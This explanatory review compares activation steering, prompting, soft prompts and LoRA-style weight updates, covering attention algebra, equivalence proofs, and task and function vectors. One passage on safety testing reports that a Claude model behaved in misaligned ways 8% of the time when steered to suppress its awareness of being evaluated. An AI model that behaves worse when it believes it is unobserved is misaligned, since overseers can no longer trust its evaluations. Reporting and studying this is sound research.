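# Are steering vectors equivalent to prompts or to small weight updates?

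## Three ways to change a model's behaviour, and what "equivalent" can mean

A large language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. After training, developers or users often want the model to behave differently, for example to answer more formally or to stop agreeing with whatever the user believes. They can do this in three ways. They can write instructions or examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues. They can add a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs. This is called activation steering. Or they can train only a small number of the model's parameters further, which is called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare the three as changes to the input, the activations and the weights.

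In practice, these are separate techniques that use different tools and resources. But several papers, most from 2025 and 2026, argue that some of them are the same operation in different notation, while others from the same years prove that they are not. Much of the apparent conflict arises because these papers use "equivalent" for at least four different relations.

### Inside one transformer layer

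The models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), looks up a vector for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

Each layer does two things in turn, attention and then a small neural network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Write h_i for the activation of token i as it enters the layer. In the form that Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use, the layer computes

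h_i′ = h_i + Attn(h_1, …, h_i)

h_i (next layer) = h_i′ + MLP(h_i′)

Both steps add their result to the token's existing vector. At any depth, that vector is therefore the token's original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Steering adds an experimenter's vector to this sum in the same way that a layer adds its output.

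Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's activation by three weight matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v for that token. To compute its output for token i, it takes the dot product of q_i with the key of every token up to and including i, divides by the square root of the key dimension d, exponentiates, and normalises so that the results sum to one. These are the attention weights a_ij, and the head's output is the average of the values under them:

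o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j,  with a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l / √d)

The MLP works on each token separately. In the version of Vaswani and colleagues it is max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors called biases. It follows that attention is the only place where anything passes from one token to another, and it passes only forwards. Whatever a prompt does to a later token, it does through the keys and values that attention averages over. (Transformers also normalise the scale of these vectors; Elhage and colleagues leave that out of their algebra, and so do the formulas here.)

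Training sets a model's weights, meaning its weight matrices and biases, which then stay the same for every text. The model computes new activations for each text and discards them afterwards.

### The interventions and their formulas

**Prompting.** Placing a context C before an input x makes the model compute p(y | C, x) instead of p(y | x). The model's parameters don't change. When the model does a task based on worked examples or instructions in the context, researchers call this in-context learning (ICL). Inside an attention head, the sum in the formula for o_i now also includes the tokens of C. The attention weights must still sum to one, so the prompt both adds new values and takes weight away from the tokens that were already there. The user stores a piece of text and needs no access beyond a text box. As drawbacks, Ostermann and colleagues list sensitivity to phrasing and to the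 order of examples, and the limit on context length.

Soft prompts and prefixes do the same with vectors that correspond to no word. For a soft prompt, a developer places trained vectors p_1, …, p_k in front of the input embeddings, giving the sequence [p_1, …, p_k, x_1, …, x_n]. For a prefix, the developer adds trained entries to the keys and values of each layer. Finding the vectors requires gradients (the model's error traced back through all its layers), and using them requires a way to feed in something other than text. Both methods also take up room in the sequence. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, object that a prefix shortens the sequence left for the task, and report that it was hard to optimise, with performance not rising steadily as they trained more parameters.

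**Additive steering.** Here the experimenter chooses a layer and replaces its activations by

h → h + m·v

where v is the steering vector and the number m sets its strength. The commonest source of v is a difference in means. Collect activations on a set D₊ of texts that show some trait and on a set D₋ of texts that do not, and subtract the averages:

v = mean of h over D₊ − mean of h over D₋

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied this recipe to multiple-choice questions with two answers. They made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the answer that matched the behaviour and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the residual stream at that letter, subtracted the opposite answer's activations from the matching answer's, and averaged the differences over the whole set. They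 argue that averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the noise in an earlier method that used a single pair. In one example, a user proposes to eat only dessert at every meal. With a sycophancy vector added at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the model replied that this was a great idea when m = 2 and warned about sugar and calories when m = −2.

This recipe uses only forward passes, with no gradients. Panickssery and colleagues report that it takes under five minutes on one GPU, compared with ten minutes on two GPUs for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The recipe does require access to the running model's internals, both to read activations and to change them. The only things to store afterwards are a single vector, a choice of layer and a strength.

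Researchers differ on which tokens receive the vector, and this affects what they can prove. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines steering as addition at every position in the context window. Zhu and Zhu start at the last token of the prompt and stop soon after, sometimes after that one token. Related methods change what is added. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small function of the activation in place of a constant vector, and a task vector comes from a prompt with worked examples.

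**Small weight updates.** LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W → W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. Their product BA is the same size as W but has rank at most r, so its outputs lie in a space of at most r dimensions. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. For a square matrix of that width, a full update has about 151 million entries, a LoRA update of rank four has 98,304, and a steering vector has 12,288. Using rank four on two kinds of attention matrix reduced the file for an adapted GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. The developer can keep this file separate, or add BA to W once and run the model at its original speed. Training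 a LoRA update requires access to the model's weights and gradients.

One can go further and train only the biases:

b → b + Δb

Hu and colleagues include this method, BitFit, among their baselines. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, they list average scores for RoBERTa-base of 85.2 with bias-only training (0.1 million trained parameters), 87.2 with LoRA (0.3 million) and 86.4 with full fine-tuning (125 million). So a model can learn a good deal when only its constants are trained, at least on tests of that kind.

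| Intervention | Formula | What one stores | When it acts | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | p(y \| x) → p(y \| C, x) | Text | Whenever a later token attends to it | Text interface |
| Soft prompt, prefix | Extra trained vectors in the input, or among keys and values | A few vectors, per layer for a prefix | As for a text prompt | Gradients to train, model internals to run |
| Steering vector | h → h + m·v | One vector, a layer, a strength | At the tokens the experimenter chooses | Activations |
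| Bias-only training | b → b + Δb | The changed biases | At every token | Weights and gradients |
| LoRA | W → W + BA | Two thin matrices per adapted matrix | At every token | Weights and gradients |

Adding a steering vector at every token is equivalent to changing a bias, which is what bias-only training does. A linear step in the network computes Wh + b. Adding m·v to its output gives Wh + (b + m·v), which is the same step with a different bias. A stored bias applies at every token, so it can't reproduce the steering of Panickssery and colleagues, who add their vector only after the user's prompt ends.

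### Four senses of "equivalent"

Local equivalence, the weakest claim of interest, means that two interventions give the same output at one layer for one token, or for one fixed state of the model. Zhu and Zhu prove, for example, that under stated conditions a vector added to one existing token can replace an extra prompt token without changing an attention head's output at a given position. They hold the rest of the context fixed and exclude equivalence of the whole model from their scope.

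A much stronger claim is that the two modified models compute the same function, with identical output probabilities for every possible input. The bias identity above is an example, provided the vector is added at every token position. This kind of equivalence is easy to confuse with a local match, because papers can use similar terms for both. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) uses "functionally equivalent" for a match constructed for one token at a time.

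Two interventions are behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of outputs on some set of tasks, whatever happens inside the model. This is a weaker condition than computing the same function, and in practice it interests more people. Experiments can test it, but the results hold only for the tasks tested, so two interventions that both make a model agreeable on fifty questions may still differ on another.

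Finally, two interventions may produce the same activations at every layer. This is stricter than computing the same function. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that touches it to compensate, every activation would change but the model's outputs would stay the same. When one of the interventions is a prompt, the prompted run contains tokens that the other run lacks, so we can compare only the positions they share.

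A small calculation shows how a claim can be exactly true for one token and false as a claim about the function. Dherin and colleagues ask what change to the first weight matrix W of the MLP would make up for deleting the prompt. In their simplified layer, which leaves out the additions to the residual stream, W multiplies the output of attention directly. Let A(x) be that output at token x without the prompt and A(C, x) the output with it, and let δ = A(C, x) − A(x). The smallest change that works is

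ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying out gives (W + ΔW)A(x) = WA(x) + Wδ = WA(C, x). The rest of the layer receives exactly the input it would have received with the prompt, so its output is identical. This kind of weight change is called a token patch.

For example, suppose W is the two-dimensional identity matrix. At token x, attention gives (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 1) with it, so δ = (0, 1). The formula yields the matrix that sends (a, b) to (0, a), and the patched layer turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), which matches the prompted output. At another token x′, suppose attention gives (0, 2) without the prompt and (1, 2) with it. The patch for x sends (0, 2) to zero, so it changes nothing at x′, where the prompt would have added (1, 0). Adding δ to the attention output as a steering vector also works at x but fails at x′, where it gives (0, 3) instead of (1, 2).

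A different matrix, which sends (a, b) to (b/2, a), works for both tokens. But it fails on a third token, where attention gives (1, 2) and the prompt has no effect, because the matrix still adds (1, 1). In this toy layer, one matrix can replace the prompt for all tokens only if the shift that the prompt causes is a linear function of the attention output. One vector can do so only if the shift is the same for every token. If the shift depends on the input in a more complicated way, each token has its own exact patch, but no single patch works for all of them.

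### Five views, and what depends on them

Five positions recur in the literature, and they do not all contradict one another.

- A prompt is a shift in activations: *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) <br>

The effect of a prompt on a later token is the difference between that token's activations with and without the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* looks for simpler functions that approximate this difference.

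- A prompt is an implicit weight update: Dherin and colleagues

For a given token, deleting the context and patching the MLP's weights has the same effect as keeping the context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends this result by adding a change to the biases.

- A steering vector is a restricted weight update: Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*

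Full weight updates, LoRA and steering can all be written as (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb), where steering changes only the bias. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives a related match between weight updates and activation shifts for small changes, but also shows that the two can express different functions.

- The methods differ inside but act alike on behaviour: Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*

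Examples in a prompt and steering both change the posterior probability of a latent concept, such as a persona. The examples add evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior probability.

- Steering reaches states that no prompt can produce: Mishra and colleagues

Under their assumptions, a steered activation is almost surely not prompt-reachable, meaning that no text would produce it in the unmodified model.

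Bigelow and colleagues' claim about behaviour and Mishra and colleagues' claim about internal states can both be true. Dherin and colleagues' claim can hold for every token even if no single weight update replaces the prompt.

The practical question for someone controlling a model is whether steering offers anything that prompting and fine-tuning don't. If a steering vector did no more than a well-chosen prompt, its advantages would be that it saves tokens and has an adjustable strength, m. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that this adjustability is useful in itself, since a system prompt offers no comparable way to set the amount of a trait. If steering is a bias update, fine-tuning can in principle produce any behaviour that a vector applied at every token can, so steering's remaining advantage is convenience. Ostermann and colleagues stress that an operator can apply, adjust or remove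 a vector at once, without retraining.

Researchers also care whether findings about one method carry over to another. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) combines the updates for individual tokens into a single lasting patch, which is useful only if that patch works reasonably well for many tokens.

The same problem arises in safety testing, where more is at stake. Mishra and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses until Anthropic steered it to suppress its awareness of being evaluated. In one trial, it then showed misaligned behaviour 8% of the time. They argue that producing a behaviour with access to a model's internals does not by itself imply that a user could produce it with prompts alone. That caution seems right, but a prompt might still produce the same unsafe answers through quite different activations, and a proof about exact internal states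 does not rule that out.

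## The view that a prompt is a shift in activations

Since a prompt reaches later tokens only through attention, the algebra of a single attention head is the place to test this view. Take a token that comes after both a prompt and some other text, and call the other text the content. Let q be the token's query, and let w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) be the raw weight of context token j before normalisation. The raw weights of the content tokens add up to S_X and those of the prompt tokens to S_C. Without the prompt, the head would output o_X, the average of the content's values under these weights. With the prompt tokens alone, it would output o_C. With both present, it computes

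o = (S_X o_X + S_C o_C) / (S_X + S_C) = (1 − λ) o_X + λ o_C,  with λ = S_C / (S_X + S_C)

Here λ is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. Subtracting the old output gives the prompt's whole effect on the head:

o − o_X = λ (o_C − o_X)

Adding this vector to the head's output therefore has exactly the same effect as adding the prompt tokens. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived this identity for prefixes.

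The derivation assumes that the query and the content's keys and values are the same with and without the prompt. This holds in the first layer if we ignore position information. In deeper layers, the prompt has already changed the representations of the content that follows it, so attention to the content alone would give a different output, o_X′. The total shift becomes (o_X′ − o_X) + λ(o_C − o_X′), where λ and o_C come from the prompted run. This is still a vector, but we have to run the model with the prompt to find it.

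Stated loosely, the view is close to trivial, because any two activations differ by some vector. How closely a prompt resembles a steering vector depends on how much that difference varies from token to token.

### How the shift varies

Suppose the content is a single token with value (1, 0) and the prompt is a single token with value (0, 1). If the query gives them equal raw weights, λ is 1/2 and the output moves from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), a shift of (−0.5, 0.5). If another query gives the prompt three times as much weight as the content, λ is 3/4, the output is (0.25, 0.75), and the shift is (−0.75, 0.75). This second shift has the same direction as the first and is 1.5 times as long. An experimenter could reproduce both shifts with one steering vector by adjusting its strength for each token.

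With two content tokens, adjusting the strength is no longer enough. Let their values be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and keep the prompt's value at (0, 1). A query that gives the three tokens raw weights of 3, 1 and 4 produces (0.5, 0) without the prompt and (0.25, 0.5) with it, a shift of (−0.25, 0.5). A query with raw weights of 1, 3 and 4 goes from (−0.5, 0) to (−0.25, 0.5), a shift of (0.25, 0.5). The prompt gets half the attention in both cases, but the shifts point in different directions because the prompt displaces half of the head's earlier output, which differed between the two queries. Averaging the shifts gives (0, 0.5), which keeps the prompt's own contribution but cancels the changes caused by displacement.

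If the prompt has several tokens, o_C varies too, since different queries favour different prompt tokens. He and colleagues show that this variation has a limit. With a prefix of l vectors, o_C is always a mixture of the same l values, whatever the input. They compare this with an adapter, a small trained network that a developer inserts into a frozen model and that changes an activation by

h → h + f(h W_down) W_up

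where f is a nonlinear function and W_down squeezes the activation into r dimensions. The prefix's keys play the part of W_down, its values the part of W_up, and its length l the part of r. One difference is that an adapter simply adds its result, while a prefix also scales down the original output by 1 − λ. Another is that each attention head gets its own slice of the prefix. In a model of width 4,096 with 32 heads, 128 prefix vectors are enough for a full-rank change to every head's output, whereas an adapter needs r = 4,096 for a full-rank change to the whole attention output.

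The factor 1 − λ also means that setting a prefix's numbers to zero doesn't turn it off. An exponential is always positive, so any finite prefix takes some attention, whereas steering with m = 0 and LoRA with B = 0 both give back the original model exactly. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report written with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, classifies methods partly by this kind of difference. It treats LoRA and bias-only training as maps into the space of a model's weights that start at the pretrained model. It treats prefix tuning as an extension of the network, with a curve that does not pass through the pretrained model.

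### What a prefix can do to attention

For two content tokens j and l, the ratio of their attention weights is

a_j / a_l = exp(q·(k_j − k_l) / √d)

and no term in it comes from the prompt. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, draw the consequence for prefixes. A prefix multiplies the attention on every content token by the same factor, 1 − λ, and so can't change which of them gets the most. In their example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad", it will go on doing so under any prefix. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

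Petrov and colleagues also conclude that a prefix of one vector can only bias the output of attention in a constant direction. This is true of the term the prefix adds, λ times its value, but the net shift also includes −λo_X, so its direction can still change with the content, as in the example with two content tokens. For a longer prefix, the added term can vary within a space with as many dimensions as the prefix has vectors. They found that attention over the prefix positions stayed nearly constant across inputs, so the trained prefixes made little use of that space. They suspect this is because each prefix vector must both attract attention through its key and set the direction through its value, and the two goals conflict in training. If so, a trained prefix behaves more like a fixed steering vector than the algebra requires.

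To see whether the limit matters, they trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, and it reached 91% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it sorted digits into descending order with 85% accuracy. Tuning a prefix of length one instead gave 0% accuracy at descending order. The pretrained model attended first to the smallest digits, and the prefix could not make it attend first to the largest.

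A second model, with one layer and four heads, was trained on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in its input indicated which task to do. A prefix was enough to select any one of them, with accuracies between 90% and 98%. The attention outputs at the last input position clustered by task when the prefix was present but showed no relation to the task without it. Petrov and colleagues infer that the model computes several answers in parallel and that the prefix's shift determines which one the MLP uses, which is close to what people hope a steering vector will do.

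They then gave a 40-layer model, pretrained on the same four tasks, a prefix of length ten. It learned to sort in ascending order and add one, a combination of skills it already had, with 93% accuracy. It reached 1% on a new task, which was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. The earlier failure to sort in descending order follows directly from the identity, since that model has only one layer and one head. The counting failure is weaker evidence, because it comes from three training runs and failing to find a prefix by training doesn't prove that none exists.

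It matters how many layers the model has because a prefix in one layer can change attention in the next. Write μ for the value that a one-vector prefix adds, t_i for the attention output at token i without the prefix, and α_i for the share of attention that token i gives to it. Petrov and colleagues leave out the MLP, the residual stream and normalisation, so that the first layer's output goes straight into the second. Token i then enters the second layer as α_i μ + (1 − α_i) t_i. If H = W_Qᵀ W_K combines the second layer's query and key matrices, the score between tokens i and j is, before scaling,

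α_i α_j μᵀHμ + α_j(1 − α_i) t_iᵀHμ + α_i(1 − α_j) μᵀHt_j + (1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) t_iᵀHt_j

The term μᵀHt_j depends on the content of token j, so the prefix can now make some content tokens more prominent than others. The prefix can't add an arbitrary interaction between t_i and t_j, which fine-tuning can do by changing H.

A steering vector v gives almost the same expression. If one adds v to every token's activation h before a layer's attention, and again ignores normalisation, the score becomes

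h_iᵀHh_j + vᵀHh_j + h_iᵀHv + vᵀHv

The last two terms are the same for every j, so they drop out when the attention weights are normalised. This leaves the original score plus vᵀHh_j, and the added term favours some tokens over others. Steering can therefore change relative attention in the layer where it is applied, while a prefix can do so only from the next layer on. Apart from the α factors, the two effects have the same form. This supports the analogy between the two methods, but the difference in layers means that the analogy has to specify where in the network the shift happens.

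Measurements in larger models are consistent with this. Petrov and colleagues put a prefix in the first layer of the language model LLaMA and found that relative attention over the content did not change. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the wider claim that prefixes can't alter attention. In its experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more. These results are compatible because the identity fixes only the ratios of attention among content tokens, and only in a layer whose other inputs are unchanged. The overall pattern still changes when a prefix takes a large share of the attention, and deeper layers receive different inputs. The paper also argues that prefix tuning's poor performance must have another cause, since it performed badly even when it changed attention.

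The limit also depends on the model's existing weights. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one trained input vector can make the model map each possible input token to any output token they choose. The vector serves as a lookup table, and the hand-built weights read off the right entry. So there is no general rule that a small shift can only cause a small change in behaviour. But there is no reason to expect a model trained on ordinary text to contain such weights. Even in an ordinary model, varying an input vector can produce more outputs than changing a single token. In LLaMA-7B, the 32,000 possible single-token prompts gave 24,426 different completions, while varying one input vector gave at least 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens. Li and Liang (2021) found in *Prefix-Tuning* that training only the input embeddings performed significantly worse than training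 a prefix at every layer.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find a related limit on prompting without looking at attention. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, with its training data as the prior and the prompt as evidence. For some target tasks, no prompt gives the best predictor, and getting it requires changing the weights.

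### Steering one token to imitate a prompt

The identity gives a vector to add to an attention head's output. Experimenters more often add steering vectors to the residual stream, which changes the keys and values of existing tokens before attention combines them. Zhu and Zhu ask whether adding a vector there can also reproduce the effect of an added prompt token.

They consider one head in one layer. A prompt token p follows the last token t of the input, and a later token with activation h and query q attends to both. In the steered version there is no p, and the activation h_t becomes h_t + r. Their theorem states that some r makes the head's output at h exactly equal to the prompted output, provided that there is a direction z with

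W_V z = 0 and q·(W_K z) ≠ 0

Moving a token's activation along z changes how much attention the token gets but doesn't change its value. Such a direction seems likely to exist in ordinary models, because a head's values usually have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. W_V therefore sends many directions to zero, and there is no suitable z only if none of these directions affects the token's attention score with the query.

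Under this condition, one token can do the work of two. Let w_t and w_p be the raw weights of t and p. The steered token needs the value (w_t v_t + w_p v_p) / (w_t + w_p), the weighted average of the two original values, and the raw weight w_t + w_p. It then contributes as much to the numerator and denominator of attention as the original pair did. Zhu and Zhu construct

r = [w_p / (w_t + w_p)] (h_p − h_t) + c z

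The first term moves the activation part of the way from t to p, which gives the right value. The number c then sets the key so that q·(W_K r) = √d · log((w_t + w_p) / w_t), which gives the right weight.

We can apply this construction to the earlier example with two content tokens. The first query gave raw weights of 3 to the content token with value (1, 0), 1 to the content token with value (−1, 0), and 4 to the prompt. To match the prompt's effect by steering the second content token, we need to give that token a raw weight of 5 and the value (−0.2, 0.8). The head's output is then [3·(1, 0) + 5·(−0.2, 0.8)] / 8 = (0.25, 0.5), the same as with the prompt.

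The second query had raw weights of 1, 3 and 4, and its prompted output was (−0.25, 0.5). With the same r, the steered token has the value (−0.2, 0.8). Any weighted average of (1, 0) and (−0.2, 0.8) has a first coordinate of at least −0.2, so this r can't produce the required −0.25, however much attention the steered token gets. A different r would work, but it would have to be built for the second query.

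According to Zhu and Zhu, a given r does transfer to another state if the change in the query is orthogonal (at right angles) to both k_p − k_t and W_K r. The first condition keeps the ratio of attention between the prompt token and t the same, and the second keeps the factor by which steering multiplies t's raw weight the same. In the example, the ratio went from 4:1 to 4:3, which breaks the first condition.

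If the head's keys have 128 dimensions, the query can still move freely in at least 126 of them, but a query picked at random would almost never satisfy the requirements exactly. The two excluded directions also determine how the query responds to the prompt and to the steering. For most tokens, then, the size of the error is what matters.

Zhu and Zhu bound it by a quantity that grows linearly with ρ, the distance from the new query to the set of queries for which the match is guaranteed:

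error ≤ D · (2‖k_p − k_t‖ + ‖W_K r‖) / (4√d) · ρ

Here D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, and the error can never exceed D. The 4 appears because softmax makes a token's share of attention a logistic function of its score, and the slope of that function is at most 1/4. A vector built for one query should therefore work reasonably well for queries close to it.

### Longer prompts

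For a single query, the same condition guarantees an exact match for a prompt of several tokens and for one vector added at several positions. The match is harder to transfer to other queries, because a new query must preserve the relative weights of all the prompt tokens and steered tokens, and each token can add another direction in which the query must not move. With m prompt tokens and k steered ones, there can be up to m + k such directions. For a head with 128-dimensional keys and one steered token, a prompt of 127 tokens could rule out every direction, and the guarantee would then cover only the query for which the vector was built. Many system prompts are longer than that. In practice, the keys of different tokens may be far from independent, which would leave the query more directions in which it could move.

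Zhu and Zhu tested this on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. The number of free dimensions fell as they added prompt tokens or steered tokens. They then fitted a vector to reproduce the effect of a four-token prompt by steering one input token and three generated ones. The error was very small at the reference query and grew as they moved the query away from the matching set. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. It is encouraging that the pattern held in a real model, whose attention includes normalisation and position encoding that the proofs leave out. But Zhu and Zhu chose the perturbations in the distance test themselves, some from the sensitive directions and others at random, so the test confirms the geometry but doesn't show how far queries move from the matching set in ordinary text.

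Steering more positions therefore doesn't make the imitation more robust. A related result gives the strength needed to replace steering at many positions with steering at one. It is the original strength multiplied by the total attention on all the steered positions and divided by the attention on the chosen one. If two steered positions have attention shares of 1/4 and 3/4, steering only the first takes four times the strength. The attention output would match exactly if steering left the attention weights unchanged. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering at 128 positions with steering at one, and of the strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the smallest average difference in attention output. They use the result to explain how greater strength can make up for steering fewer tokens, but note that matching the attention output does not determine which strength controls behaviour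 best.

### From one head to a whole model

All the heads in a layer receive the same steered activation, so a vector that works for one head may be wrong for another. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads and two-dimensional activations. One head uses the first coordinate as the value and the second as the key, and the other head does the reverse. Each head can match its prompted output if it gets its own vector, but no shared vector matches both. Making the values negative enough requires lowering both coordinates, but lowering a coordinate also reduces the attention that the token gets in the other head. By symmetry, both coordinates would have to equal some −u with u / (1 + eᵘ) ≈ 0.42, but that expression is always below 1/e, about 0.37.

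The layer as a whole may still match. It multiplies each head's output by an output matrix and adds the results, so errors in different heads can cancel. Zhu and Zhu show that with a different output matrix, their two mismatched heads produce exactly the right sum. They also give the equations that a shared vector must satisfy, but these may have no solution.

The theorems do not establish anything across layers, because they hold the context and the query fixed, while in a running model a change in one layer alters both in the layers above. Zhu and Zhu mention the possibility of looking for a separate vector at every layer but do not pursue it. In free generation, the contexts also diverge once the prompted and steered models choose different words.

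The vectors in these proofs also differ from those people normally use for steering. Each is built for a particular prompt, context and query, whereas a difference in means is computed from many examples and used for all inputs. Zhu and Zhu prompted a model to respond safely and solved for a vector that matched the resulting attention output at the first generated token as closely as possible across all heads. They then compared it with a safety direction computed from 100 harmless and 100 harmful training examples. In the main text they call the two "highly correlated", but in the appendix they report positive cosine similarities across the tested layers and describe the alignment as partial. One would expect partial alignment if the prompt's shifts share a common component but also vary with the input.

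## Task vectors and function vectors: extracting a prompt's effect and adding it back

The shift a prompt causes in a model's activations varies from token to token, but the variation may be too small to change the model's answers. To test this, researchers record an activation vector while the model runs on a prompt with worked examples, then insert that vector into a new run without the examples. If the model still does the task, one vector was enough to replace the examples. Two groups published such experiments in October 2023, and most later work builds on them.

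### Patching one activation

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". They proposed that the early layers compute a vector θ from the examples S, and that the later layers then apply the rule that θ represents to the query x. If T([S, x]) is the model's output on the examples followed by the query, the claim is

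T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

An ordinary run can't confirm this. The early layers have access to the query, so θ may already contain the answer, and the later layers have access to the examples, so they may not need θ. Hendel and colleagues therefore split the computation between two runs. First, they put a dummy query such as "Plum →" after the examples and recorded the activation of the final arrow at layer L. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's activation at layer L with the recorded one, a technique called patching. Since the second run has no examples and the recorded vector contains nothing about corn, the model must combine the vector with the new query to answer correctly.

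Patching can only work at a middle layer. Before the first layer, the arrow's vector is its embedding, which is the same with or without examples, so patching changes nothing. After the last layer, the arrow's vector fully determines the prediction, so patching would produce the colour of a plum. Hendel and colleagues picked the best layer on a development set, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in models of different sizes.

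The experiments covered 18 tasks in seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks included finding the next letter of the alphabet, translating single words, forming plurals and naming countries' capitals, and every answer was a single token. On average, the patched runs kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, which is the models' accuracy with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a patch, the models reached only 10–20% of that accuracy.

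The averages combine tasks with very different results. Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish with 76% accuracy when given examples, but only 26% when given the patch. On the next-letter task, Pythia 12B did better with the patch (96%) than with examples (76%). The patched model is therefore not computing quite the same function as the prompted one. These results support approximate behavioural equivalence on simple tasks.

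Hendel and colleagues also tested whether a model uses this vector when the examples are still available. They left the examples for one task in the prompt and replaced the final token's activation with the vector for another task. The model mostly followed the vector rather than the examples. With examples of the next-letter task and a vector for capitalising, it capitalised the letter 77% of the time. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

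The vectors were also fairly stable across prompts, as they would probably need to be for one vector to replace many prompts. In LLaMA 7B, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from different examples and dummy queries, and vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks.

### Summing the outputs of a few heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a cruder method. They averaged the last token's activation over many prompts containing examples of antonyms, then added the average to a run on a zero-shot prompt, which contained no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this gave 24.3% accuracy on antonyms. They then looked for the attention heads responsible using causal mediation analysis, which changes one component at a time and measures the effect on the output.

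For each head, they computed its mean output ā at the last token over prompts that demonstrate a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "night", and the examples no longer showed the task. They ran the model on such a prompt, replaced the output of one head with ā, and measured how far the correct answer recovered:

effect = p(correct | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā) − p(correct | shuffled prompt)

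They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, which were 10 of 448 in GPT-J and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' mean outputs on that task. The selected heads are the same for every task, and only their mean outputs differ.

Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. The table shows accuracy averaged over six tasks. They scored only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so you can read the figures as shares of few-shot performance.

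| Model | Bare query | Bare query with function vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector works much better with shuffled examples than with none. Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of word expected, and the heads were selected for supplying what such prompts lack. A function vector therefore probably carries the rule better than it carries the format. On 34 further tasks, accuracy on queries without examples was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

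The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When Todd and colleagues put a word into sentences such as "The word 'x' means" and added the antonym vector, GPT-J produced the antonym in 46–68% of cases, depending on the sentence. Without the vector, it did so in at most 3% of cases. With the English–French vector, it sometimes went on to translate the rest of the sentence.

A function vector does more than make a certain set of words more likely. The vector for capitals does decode directly into a list of capital cities, but when Todd and colleagues built new vectors that matched only the top 100 decoded words, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Adding and subtracting function vectors can also produce vectors for new tasks. Todd and colleagues added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "capital of the first item", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item", to get a vector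 for "capital of the last item". It reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% for the model given ten examples. The same method reached only 6% for translating the last item into French, compared with 45% for the model given examples.

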